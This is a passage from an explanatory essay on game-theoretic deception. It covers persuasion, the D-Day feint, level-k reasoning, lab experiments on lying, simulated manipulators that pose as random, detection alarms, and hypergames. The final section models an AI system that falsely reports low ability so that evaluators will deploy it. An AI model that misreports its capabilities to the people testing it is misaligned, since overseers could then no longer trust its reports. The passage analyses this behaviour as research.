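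With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability one half, which is just enough to convict if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. The judge convicts 60 defendants and acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

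The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and reasons correctly at every step. Even so, only 70 of the 100 verdicts are right, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, much as the leader in the first section did by committing to toss a coin.

The prosecutor is limited because a rational judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief before it. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a general method. They plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, which for the prosecutor gives a step from 0 to 1 at a belief of one half. They then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. Up to one half, this curve is a straight line from 0 to 1, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6, the highest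 conviction rate any investigation can achieve. Persuasion works for the prosecutor because unfavourable evidence does no harm when the judge would have acquitted anyway.

If the prosecutor could choose what to report after seeing the result, the judge would ignore the report and acquit everyone, just as the follower in the first section ignored the leader's announcement. The prosecutor's advantage therefore depends on commitment, and also on predicting the judge's reply accurately. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, not how many are guilty. With a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the guilty share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. If the prosecutor designs the investigation for a share of 30% and the true share is even one point lower, slightly less than half of the incriminated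 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts none of them.

### Mortals and sophisticates

The Allies couldn't bind themselves to disclose their plans, so commitment doesn't explain Fortitude. Crawford's model drops mutual consistency instead. Some players on each side are "mortal" and follow a fixed rule based on a few steps of reasoning. Others are "sophisticated". They know how common each kind of player is and choose a best reply to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players. No player can see which kind of opponent they face.

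The mortal rules start from the literal meaning of the message. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects belief announces Normandy and attacks Calais. A receiver who expects this lie inverts the message and defends Calais. A sender who expects inversion announces Calais and attacks there, which is Kongming's trick. However long the chain, every mortal sender is either a liar or a truth-teller, and every mortal receiver is either a believer or an inverter. All the mortal senders attack Calais, the more valuable target.

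In a population chosen to illustrate the feint, 45% of receivers believe the message, 15% invert it and 40% are sophisticated. Among senders, 60% lie, 20% tell the truth and 20% are sophisticated.

A sophisticated sender can announce Calais and attack Normandy. Believers and sophisticated receivers both defend Calais, so the sender wins 1 point against 85% of opponents, an average of 0.85. The reverse feint, announcing Normandy and attacking Calais, does worse because it wins 1.4 points but only against believers, an average of 0.63.

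A sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" knows that the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller heading for Calais or a sophisticated sender heading for Normandy. Defending Calais loses 1 point half the time, an average of 0.5. Defending Normandy loses 1.4 points half the time, an average of 0.7. The receiver therefore defends Calais, even though it knows this may be what the sender wants. If it hears "Normandy", it knows the sender is lying and again defends Calais.

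This resolves both puzzles. The Germans could have defended Calais without being credulous, because some senders attack where they say they will and leaving Calais undefended risked the greater loss. The Allies couldn't have gained by reversing the feint, because sophisticated opponents would have defended Calais whatever they heard.

In general, write r for the shares of receivers who believe, r(b), and invert, r(i), and s for the shares of senders who tell the truth, s(t), and are sophisticated, s(s). The feint is an equilibrium under three conditions:

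- r(b) > r(i), so announcing Calais misleads more mortal receivers than announcing Normandy.
- a · r(b) + r(i) < 1, so a win worth 1 against everyone except the inverters beats a win worth a against the believers alone.
- s(s) < a · s(t), so a sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" still prefers to defend it.

Crawford sets a = 1.4 and assumes three times as many believers as inverters and three times as many liars as truth-tellers. The feint then succeeds if fewer than 58% of receivers are believers and fewer than 26% of senders are sophisticated. Crawford calls these ranges plausible but does not estimate them from data.

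If more than 58% of receivers believe, the sophisticated sender does better with the reversed feint. The 2019 lecture overlooks this case when it says that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated senders trying for the more valuable win. The earlier analysis supports the narrower claim that a sophisticated receiver never loses Calais in the equilibria where sophisticated players don't randomise.

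In the example, believers lose 1.04 on average, inverters 0.28 and sophisticated receivers 0.20. All three figures depend on the mistakes of mortal senders, who attack Calais too often. Even though the feint works on them, sophisticated receivers lose less than the 7/12 (about 0.58) they would lose if everyone were sophisticated.

It is doubtful that the feint deceives the sophisticated receivers, since they know the exact odds. By Sobel's definition of deception, with the planned attack treated as the state of the world, announcing "Calais" deceives only the believers. Announcing "Normandy" would have made the sophisticated receivers certain of an attack on Calais, which is further from the truth. The sender steers them by relying on a risk they knowingly accept, and can do so only because some senders tell the truth.

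This suggests that the advantage may not last. Crawford points out that sophisticated players earn more than mortals of the same role, so their numbers should grow. Once they are common on both sides, they randomise, every type earns the same as in the game without messages, and lying no longer pays. The argument requires types to spread according to their payoffs, which is more plausible for poker players than for generals planning one invasion. (In repeated play a deeper reasoner has another option, which is to teach its opponent a false picture of how it behaves.)

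The model also assumes that sophisticated players know the shares of each type. Crawford answers that these are simple facts about people that a player could learn from other conflicts. This seems reasonable for judging roughly whether believers outnumber inverters, but less so for a threshold like 26%.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The mortals are level-k reasoners. A level-k model begins with a level-0 player, who doesn't think strategically and may exist only in other players' imaginations. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 understands the game but assumes that everyone else is exactly one step behind.

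The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong makes the assumption less rigid. A level-k player believes that others are spread over all the levels from 0 to k − 1 and chooses the best reply to that mixture. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Players know the relative sizes of the levels below them but overlook everyone at their own level or above. Camerer and colleagues found that a τ near 1.5 fits many games. At that value, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and the remaining 7% higher. A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1, and so believes they make up 40% and 60% of the other players.

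Crawford (2005), in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, gives an example that resembles D-Day without announcements. An attacker gets 2 for reaching an undefended good site and 1 for reaching an undefended poor one. The defender gets 1 for guarding whichever site the attacker chooses. In equilibrium the attacker goes to each site half the time, because only equal odds make the defender indifferent between guarding one site and the other.

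The cognitive hierarchy model, with τ = 1.62, predicts instead that 68% of attackers choose the good site, compared with 72% in the experiment. Level-0 attackers toss a coin, so half of that 20% choose the good site. The 32% at level 1 and the 26% at level 2 all choose it because it pays more. Attackers at level 3 and above choose the poor site because they expect enough defenders at the good one to make the poor one slightly better. The hierarchy is less accurate than the equilibrium for defenders, predicting that 74% guard the good site, while both the equilibrium and the data give 67%. Crawford judges that the hierarchy fits better overall, and it does, but only because it predicts the attackers' choices better.

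### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Most experiments on lying use games in which the two sides' interests partly conflict. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of these games assumes that a sender knows a quantity that the receiver wants to learn, and wants the receiver to overestimate it. In equilibrium the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The ranges widen as the two sides' interests diverge, until the message carries no information.

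Cai and Wang (2006) tested this theory in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. They found what they call overcommunication, in which senders' messages reveal more about the truth than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers rely on those messages more than they would in that equilibrium. Average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium payoffs.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a similar game with 60 students at the California Institute of Technology. The sender saw a secret number S and sent a message M, and the receiver then chose an action A. All three ranged from 1 to 5. The receiver earned 110 − 20 · |S − A|^1.4 points and so wanted A to equal S. The sender earned 110 − 20 · |S + b − A|^1.4 points and so wanted A to equal S + b, where the bias b was 0, 1 or 2. In the main version, 36 of the students played 45 rounds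 with changing partners.

With no bias, telling the truth is an equilibrium. With b = 1, the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether S is 1 or something higher. With b = 2, the receiver should ignore the message and always choose 3. The correlations in the table show how closely messages followed the truth, actions followed messages, and actions followed the truth.

| Bias | S and M | M and A | S and A | S and A in equilibrium |
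|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The strongest evidence of overcommunication comes from b = 2, where senders revealed some of the truth and receivers acted on it. With b = 1, receivers' actions followed the truth less closely than in the most informative equilibrium.

The receivers did not benefit from the extra information. With b = 2 they averaged 80.6 points, and they would have averaged 80.8 by ignoring every message and choosing 3. They trusted the messages too much. The best reply to these senders was to choose 2 after any message from 1 to 4, and 3 after a 5.

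Wang and colleagues also inferred each sender's level from its messages. They defined a level-0 sender as truthful and a level-0 receiver as one who believes the message. With b = 1 and a true number of 2, a level-0 sender reports 2. A level-1 sender reports 3 because it expects the receiver to believe it, and a level-2 sender reports 4 because it expects the receiver to discount the message. An equilibrium sender reports 5. When the true number is 5, all of them report 5, so a single round may reveal nothing about the sender's level. The researchers compared each sender's messages over all rounds with each level's predictions and picked the level that fitted best, allowing for occasional mistakes.

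In the main version, one of the 17 senders fitted level 0, four fitted level 1, three fitted level 2, four fitted equilibrium, and four fitted a sophisticated rule, the best reply to how receivers actually behaved. One fitted none of these rules. The rules predicted between 51% and 91% of the classified senders' messages exactly. Almost half the senders did at least as well as the equilibrium rule, more than we would expect if people were shallow reasoners. But the categories overlap, since the sophisticated rule gives the same messages as level 2 when b = 1 and as equilibrium when b = 2.

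The researchers tracked some senders' eyes to learn how they reasoned, as well as what they chose. Senders looked at the row of payoffs for the true number about five times as long as at any other row (3.8 seconds against 0.7). A sender thinking from the receiver's point of view would have studied the other rows more, because the receiver didn't know the number. Level-1 and level-2 senders also tended to look at the payoffs that their level of reasoning requires.

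Wang and colleagues used these eye movements to predict the secret number. They fitted a statistical model to the messages and the rows that senders looked at longest, then tested it on rounds they had held back. The model was wrong 29% of the time with b = 1 and 38% with b = 2, while real receivers picked the wrong number 59% and 78% of the time. A receiver who used the predictions would have earned 16 to 21% more. However, the senders didn't know that anyone would use their eye movements this way. If they had known, they could have looked at misleading rows.

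### Does honesty explain it better?

People may tell the truth more often than equilibrium predicts because they dislike lying, in which case limited reasoning would explain little of their honesty. In the eye-tracking data, senders' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which could indicate guilt, although mental effort also makes pupils dilate. But senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, averaging 0.88 against 0.71 for the others. If guilt about the receiver's losses restrained them, they should have told smaller lies.

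*Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Teams made the decisions, and the experiment compared strategic with non-strategic communication. When senders held private information, the vast majority of strategic truth-telling matched the best reply to the sender's own beliefs. Most of these senders told the truth because they expected to benefit from it, which supports the level-k account. Their honesty therefore doesn't reliably predict how they would treat a more trusting receiver.

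The experiments show that people send and trust cheap talk when they wouldn't in equilibrium, but it's less certain how far this applies to D-Day. Even with b = 2, the sender and the receiver both prefer a higher action when the number is higher, so they have a common interest that enemies lack. Senders also lied about a number they had seen, while the Allies lied about what they were going to do.

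### Who is level 0?

A level-k model's predictions depend on how level 0 behaves, which the modeller chooses. In games without messages, level 0 usually picks at random. If level-0 senders also announced targets at random, level-1 receivers would ignore the announcement, higher levels would have no reason to expect anyone to heed it, and the model would no longer predict a feint. For bets between people with different private information, Crawford goes back to a random level 0, even though that information bears on their choices.

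Crawford defends the truthful starting point by arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, work out its literal meaning before they think about the speaker's motives. Senders in the eye-tracking experiment concentrated on the true number, which is consistent with this. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran both the five-number game and a three-number version in Taiwan, found similar overcommunication, and could again sort people into levels. This is reasonable support for one family of games. For a new kind of game, the modeller still has to guess where people start, and a model with the wrong level 0 would mispredict every level above it.

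### Levels that shift, and people who won't predict

Some evidence indicates that a person's level is stable from one game to the next. Crawford reports an experiment with Miguel Costa-Gomes in which 88 people played 16 different guessing games without feedback. Of these people, 43 made the exact guess predicted by a single rule in at least 7 of the games, although there were hundreds of possible guesses. Among the 43, 20 followed level 1, 12 followed level 2, 3 followed level 3 and 8 followed equilibrium.

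But all 16 of those games had the same form, and a small change to the sender-receiver experiment made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues paired the same two people for every round and displayed the bias on the screen, a third of the senders fitted level 0, compared with one of the 17 who changed partners. They suspect that dealing repeatedly with one partner made people more truthful. Other experimenters have changed what players believe about their opponents' ability to separate those beliefs from the limits of the players' own reasoning.

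A level is therefore better understood as how someone plays in a particular setting than as a fixed trait. The same caution applies to levels estimated for language models. Crawford's feint holds up fairly well against this criticism, because the sender needs only the shares of believers and inverters in the setting at hand. A manipulator who relies on an individual's level is more exposed, because a double bluff prepared for a level-1 receiver will fail if that person is more trusting that day.

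*Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Level-k players always think they can predict their opponents, because they assume everyone else reasons less than they do. But a real player may suspect that the opponent is cleverer and give up on predicting. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

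To detect such players, the researchers had people choose actions in two games and then state how much each game was worth to them. In the simpler game, the opponent had one action that was best whatever the player did, so anyone who trusted the opponent to be rational could count on a payoff of 12. In the larger game, each side had four actions, and the opponent had none that was always best. Under level-k or cognitive hierarchy reasoning, a player who trusted the opponent to be rational should expect more than 12 from the larger game. Someone who could predict the opponent should therefore value the larger game more, so players who valued the simpler game at least as highly revealed that they could not predict the opponent.

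About half of the choices were consistent with this inability to predict. The share was 64% among people who believed their opponent was rational. This estimate is probably conservative, because the larger game also contained a safe action for anyone who doubted the opponent's rationality, and two further games controlled for other explanations. Participants were told whether they faced an economics doctoral student or an undergraduate, but roughly 70% reasoned the same way against both. Another 12% could predict only the undergraduates and, surprisingly, 18% could predict only the doctoral students.

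These results are a serious problem for the assumption that everyone reasons at some level of the level-k model. Level-k theorists' best defense is that an announcement makes prediction easier by giving the receiver a literal meaning to start from. The players in these games exchanged no messages, so they had no such starting point. Nobody knows yet whether the same people would start predicting if their opponents spoke to them first.

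A German commander who stopped trying to predict the Allies could defend Normandy with probability 5/12, whatever they announced. In the example population he would lose 7/12, or 0.58, on average. That is more than the inverters or the sophisticated receivers lose but little more than half of what the believers lose, and no announcement could increase his average loss.

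## A sender who poses as random: nested models of other minds

When two agents meet repeatedly, the target learns from what the manipulator does, so the manipulator can choose early moves that mislead the target. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated such a manipulator in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. It splits money with a target over 12 rounds, opening with a generous offer so that the target will think it makes offers at random, and then keeps nearly everything. The ℵ (aleph) stands for opponents that an agent cannot model.

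### Beliefs about beliefs

The simulation builds on the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent that can't see the true state of its surroundings. It assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks actions based on their expected long-run payoff. In the interactive version, the hidden state includes another agent's type, which consists of its goals and its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so beliefs can nest.

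The number of layers is the agent's depth of mentalising. The lowest depth is −1, for an agent that reacts to what has happened and has no model of anyone. A depth-0 agent assumes others only react, and tries to work out what they want. A depth-1 agent assumes others have depth 0, so it has beliefs about what they believe about it. As in the level-k models of the D-Day feint, each agent assumes the other's depth is exactly one below its own.

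Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Write b(θ) for an agent's belief that the other has type θ, and P(a|θ) for the chance that this type would take action a. After the agent sees a, its belief in θ becomes

b(θ) · P(a|θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(a|θ′)

where the sum runs over every type the agent considers possible. A depth-1 agent can run this formula on the target's behalf. For each action open to it, it computes what the target would come to believe, how the target would then act, and what that would be worth in later rounds. It may therefore accept a loss now to create a profitable belief. (Opponent shaping, a related technique, acts on how the opponent learns without going through its beliefs.)

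The target can't model the manipulator in return. A depth-0 target considers only opponents who have no beliefs, which excludes a depth-1 manipulator because it has beliefs about the target. If we added that manipulator to the opponents the target considers, the target would become a depth-2 agent, and a depth-3 manipulator would then be missing. In general, a depth-(k + 1) agent's mind contains a full model of a depth-k agent. To represent that mind, the depth-k agent would need a full model of itself inside one of its own beliefs, which is impossible because its stack of beliefs is finite.

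This limit applies only to finite stacks of nested models. In a Nash equilibrium, both players predict each other correctly, which Alon and colleagues attribute to common knowledge, which has infinitely many layers. Even under this limit, a shallow agent can notice that its predictions have failed.

### The generous opening

In each round of the game, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

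The depth-0 receiver thinks it faces one of three simple senders. A random sender picks each offer uniformly at random and ignores the replies. The other two are threshold senders, which want to keep as much as they can above a minimum, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They treat an accepted offer as a ceiling for later offers and a refused one as a floor, so refusals push their offers up. The receiver should therefore refuse a threshold sender's low offers until they improve, but accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing doesn't affect its later offers. The depth-1 sender, which has the same goals as a threshold sender, predicts this and poses as random.

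The threshold senders sometimes stray from their favourite offer. The chance that one offers an amount *a* is proportional to exp(−*a*/T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how often it strays. The sender's minimum doesn't affect these chances because it lowers the value of every accepted offer by the same amount. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, used T = 0.05 in a pilot version of the game. At that temperature, a threshold sender opens with 0 about 86% of the time and with 0.3 only 0.2% of the time, while a random sender opens with 0.3 about 9% of the time.

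Suppose the receiver starts by giving each of the three types a one-third chance, and accepts offers of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Its beliefs then develop as follows:

| Round | Offer | Chance from a random sender | Chance from a threshold sender | Belief in "random" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.091 | 0.002 | 95.5% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.117 | 94.3% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.119 | 92.6% |

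The opening offer accounts for nearly all of the receiver's mistaken belief that the sender is random. The later offers of 0.1 correct that belief very slowly, because a threshold sender would make them only a little more often than a random one. If the sender kept offering 0.1 and the receiver kept accepting, the receiver would still assign a 52% probability to a random sender after the twelfth round. The sender would have kept 10.6 units and given away 1.4, whereas a truly random sender would have given away about 6.

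In simulations by Alon and colleagues, a depth-1 sender with a minimum of 0.1 kept on average about 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a minimum of 0.5 kept about 70% more. The receiver believed throughout that the sender was random.

The trick depends on how predictable the threshold senders are. In the main 2024 simulations, T was 0.01, so a threshold sender almost always offered 0 at first. A single positive offer therefore made the receiver nearly certain that the sender was random. The formulas in the 2026 paper use T = 0.1 and exclude offers of 0. With those settings, a threshold sender opens with 0.1 most of the time, and an offer of 0.3 followed by one of 0.1 would lower the receiver's belief that the sender is random to 7%. In the 2026 simulations, the false belief still lasts all 12 rounds, so the code may differ from the printed formulas.

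### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues count a plan as deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- The plan pays the deceiver at least as well as any other plan.
- For some stretch of the game, the target thinks a wrong type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
- The false belief leads the target to act in a way that costs it and benefits the deceiver.
- The deceiver has a greater depth of mentalising than the target, which keeps the target from seeing through the plan.

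The sender meets the payoff condition because it chooses the plan it expects to have the highest payoff. Opening with 0.3 slightly reduces its payoff, but a receiver who recognised it as a threshold sender would have refused its low offers.

The sender's full type includes its depth, and a depth-0 receiver always gives depth-1 types a probability of zero. Read literally, the condition on beliefs would therefore hold even for a depth-1 sender that behaved openly. For this reason, Alon and colleagues also state the condition for the sender's goals alone, where it does not hold automatically. After three rounds, the receiver in the example gives the sender's true goals a probability of about 4% and "random" 93%.

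To test for harm, we would compare the receiver's choices with those of a receiver who could recognize the deception. The receiver can't make this comparison itself, so Alon and colleagues instead use the gap between what it earns and what it expected to earn. After three rounds, the receiver expects an offer of about 0.46 but gets 0.1. This measure is imperfect because a truly random sender that happened to make low offers would produce the same gap without deceiving anyone.

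The sender also meets the condition on depth, but this condition makes the definition too narrow. Alon and colleagues call poker a canonical example of deception, yet under their definition two poker players who reason at the same depth could never deceive each other. Sobel's definition requires only that the sender know something the receiver doesn't. Alon and colleagues also go beyond their own definition when they call it deceptive for a depth-0 receiver to refuse offers to push up a threshold sender's price, because threshold senders have no beliefs that could be false.

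### Bluffing about the payoffs

Alon and colleagues simulated the same kind of trick in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player never does. They choose at the same time and see each other's choices, but learn their payoffs only at the end. The entries are what the column player pays the row player:

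| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In Game 1, it therefore expects an average payoff of 2 from Top and 0.67 from Bottom, so it tends to choose Top. In Game 2, the averages are reversed. A depth-0 column player therefore takes Top as a sign of Game 1 and replies with Middle, without losing any payoff.

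In Game 1, a depth-1 row player misleads this column player by opening with Bottom. The column player concludes that they are in Game 2, chooses Left and loses 4 points. The gap between the two players' payoffs averaged 7 points. A depth-2 column player expects the bluff and answers Bottom with Right, which earns it 2 points a round. The depth-1 row player can't model an opponent that recognizes its bluff, so it attributes this reply to chance.

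### An alarm for opponents that fit no model

A receiver who uses Bayes' rule fails to detect a sender who poses as random, because the rule only compares the types on the receiver's list. Eleven offers of 0.1 in a row look nothing like random behaviour, but a random sender is as likely to make them as any other particular series of eleven offers. Alon and colleagues therefore propose a defence that checks each type separately to see whether the observed behaviour fits it at all.

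The receiver simulates 200 series of offers for each type and compresses them with the program gzip, which shrinks repetitive series more than varied ones. The real offers pass for a given type if they shrink by a typical amount for that type. A second check compares the receiver's total earnings with the totals it would expect from that type. Two parameters, δ for the offers and ω for the earnings, set how strict the checks are. At 0.1 a check accepts the middle 80% of simulated results, and at 0.3 only the middle 40%. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no type remains, it refuses every further offer, and both players get nothing for the rest of the game.

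The depth-1 sender knew all this and could simulate the alarm as well as the receiver. It still posed as random, but had to vary its offers and make some of them larger. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. When both parameters were 0.3, the sender with the lower minimum set off the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the defence.

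The earnings check is useful because an impostor must give away roughly as much as the type it imitates. Over 12 rounds, a random sender gives away 6 units on average, and with ω = 0.1 an impostor would have to give away about 4.6 to pass until the end. In the simulations, the sender imitated a random sender only while this was profitable and then set off the alarm.

A smaller gap between the players doesn't mean that the receiver earned more. Without the defence, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round. Against the sender with the lower minimum, most settings raised this amount, and the best doubled it. Against the sender with the higher minimum, the receiver earned more only when both parameters were 0.1. At stricter settings, the alarm went off early, which left the receiver with less than 0.1 per round and greatly reduced the sender's earnings.

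The alarm also goes off for senders who really are random. With both parameters at 0.1, this happened in slightly less than half of the games, and at the strictest settings in nearly all of them. Frequent false alarms are expected because a check at 0.1 rejects up to a fifth of honest results each time and the receiver never reconsiders a type it has ruled out. Even with loose settings, the receiver's average against a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. The receiver therefore loses about as much against a random sender as it gains, at best, against a disguised one. On these figures, the defence raises the receiver's overall average only if it meets impostors at least as often as random senders.

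In the game with two payoff tables, Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the depth-1 row player, whose bluff the depth-2 column player was exploiting. Payoffs stay hidden in this game, so only the check on behaviour could work. Once the alarm went off, the row player switched to the row with the best worst case. In Game 1 this is Top, the row that an honest player would have chosen. The column player then switched to Middle, and both got 0. The defence worked better here because the row player lost nothing by playing safe.

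### Why would anyone believe the threat?

Refusing every offer hurts the receiver too. If the alarm goes off after round 6 and the sender would have kept offering 0.1, the receiver loses 0.6 by refusing. A receiver who could reconsider would take the money, and a sender who foresaw this would ignore the threat. The threat works in the simulations because the receiver's program can't reconsider and the sender knows it. The receiver thus takes over the leader's advantage described in the first section by visibly committing to a reply.

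The threat, like the leader's commitment, works only if the other side knows about it. But a sender who knows how the alarm works can also find the behaviour that avoids triggering it with the least loss of payoff. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

Permanent refusal is also a harsh response to what may be an accident. Alon and colleagues suggest that a warning might be enough if the players could talk, or that the alarm could give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. The current alarm also goes off when an opponent is more generous than expected, because the earnings check has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Alon and colleagues propose a similar check on the output of language models but haven't tested one.

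### When thinking deeper backfires

The receiver could instead reason more deeply. In their 2024 study, Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a depth of 2, which helped against a depth-1 sender. The receiver saw that the sender was only pretending to be random, and deceived it in turn by refusing low offers as though it would accept nothing below 0.35. The sender with the higher minimum then raised its offers.

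The same receiver did worse against simpler opponents. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a depth-0 receiver needed two, because it suspected a trick. It lost little from this delay, but much more against threshold senders, which open with offers close to 0. A depth-1 sender posing as random would open with at least 0.1, so the receiver ruled out a trick and wrongly concluded that the offers were random. It then accepted most of them. Threshold senders raise their offers only after a refusal, so the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

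Alon and colleagues argue that paranoia may work similarly. Many psychologists have linked it to a weak grasp of other people's minds, whereas this model links it to attributing too much strategy to them. The comparison fits well when the receiver is slow to recognize a random sender, because the receiver then suspects a plot behind random offers. It fits the costly mistake less well, because there the receiver believes that nobody is steering the offers and accepts them meekly.

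In games with much noisier agents (T = 1), the depth-2 receiver mistook a random sender for a clumsy but harmless depth-1 sender. Noise alone therefore doesn't make the receiver suspicious. The receiver must also believe that the other agent is behaving oddly on purpose.

These results come from simulations and have not yet been tested in the human experiments that Alon and colleagues propose. They also assume that a depth-2 receiver can imagine only depth-1 and random senders. In the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues, a player considers every lower level at once. Alon and colleagues expect that this might remove the problem, but it would require much more computation.

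The 2026 paper offers another explanation of paranoia, in which a shallow reasoner has an oversensitive alarm. An experiment could tell the two explanations apart, because someone who mentalises too deeply should accept a threshold sender's poor offers, while someone with an oversensitive alarm should refuse everything.

### How much depth is worth having?

Ideally, an agent would adjust its depth of recursive reasoning to its opponent. Alon treats this as an unsolved problem in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* and doubts that people build a detailed model of every stranger they meet. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated agents that adjust their depth in a simple game in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*.

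Their zero-order agent only tracks what its opponent has played. If the opponent has mostly played rock, the agent expects rock and plays paper. A first-order agent that has itself been playing rock expects its opponent to answer with paper, so it plays scissors. If the opponent has been playing rock, a second-order agent thinks the opponent expects paper and will play scissors, so the agent plays rock.

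All agents start by playing like the zero-order agent. They come to trust a deeper order of reasoning only when it correctly predicts a move that no shallower order predicted, and they trust it less when it is wrong. This protects them from some of the mistakes of the depth-2 receiver, which could never conclude that its opponent was simpler than it assumed.

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one order below it and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 20 games. Scores range from −1 (lost every game) to 1 (won every game). First-order agents scored up to about 0.9 against zero-order ones, and second-order agents did almost as well against first-order ones. Third-order agents always scored below 0.3 against second-order ones. When fourth-order agents met third-order ones, whichever learned faster tended to win.

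The small number of actions doesn't explain this drop, because the results were almost the same in a version with five actions where each action still loses to exactly one other. In another five-action version, each action loses to two others, so even a correct forecast leaves two equally good replies. This makes opponents harder to predict, and the best first-order score fell to about 0.3. In earlier work on a bidding game, De Weerd and colleagues also found little benefit beyond the second order.

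This is good evidence that deeper prediction soon stops helping in games of this kind. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because these agents respond to the opponent's next move and don't plan how their own moves will change the opponent's later beliefs. A target in rock-paper-scissors can also make the opponent's depth of prediction irrelevant by choosing each action at random a third of the time, much as the German commander could by randomising.

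### Players who see different games

In the ultimatum game, the receiver knows the rules and the payoffs but is wrong about how the sender thinks. Hypergames cover a wider range of mistakes. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) describe a hypergame as a collection of perceived games, one for each player. The players may disagree about who is playing, what actions are available or what each of them wants.

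Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which one player doesn't know that scissors exists. Under the usual rules, this player should always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. If the opponent wrongly assumes that both of them see the full game, it may play each action a third of the time and break even. They call this a first-level hypergame, where nobody knows that the players' perceptions differ. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player does know. An opponent who knows that the first player is unaware of scissors plays it and wins. This advantage may last only one round, because playing scissors reveals the missing action.

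Hypergame theorists call such an outcome a strategic surprise, but their standard equilibrium concept excludes it. A hypergame Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. In the scissors example, the two perceived games have no equilibrium in common, so no hypergame Nash equilibrium exists. When one exists, each player correctly predicts the others' strategies, so nobody exploits a mistaken forecast. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 applications of hypergames and found that researchers often simplified them.

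*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) uses probabilities to describe similar disagreements. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph that shows chance events, decisions and payoffs, and what each player knows when it decides. The paper's extension, the II-MAID, contains several such graphs, each with the players' beliefs about which graph is correct. Interactive POMDPs model uncertainty about the state of the world and other agents' models, while II-MAIDs also allow players to disagree about the structure of the game.

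Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate this with a person testing whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly. The system has high ability with probability 0.1 and low ability otherwise. The person can see which it is, and wants to deploy the system only if its report is true. The system wants to be deployed, but it thinks the person is testing for dangerous abilities. It also thinks the person can't see its abilities directly and will deploy it only if it reports low ability.

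The system therefore always reports low ability. When its ability is high, the person sees that the report is false and rejects the system. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while honesty would have given it 1 every time. Its attempt at manipulation makes it worse off, even though it reasons correctly about the game it believes it is in.

Most models of private information assume a common prior, meaning the players start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. The example rules this out, because the system is certain of the wrong game and a common prior would have to give the real game zero probability.

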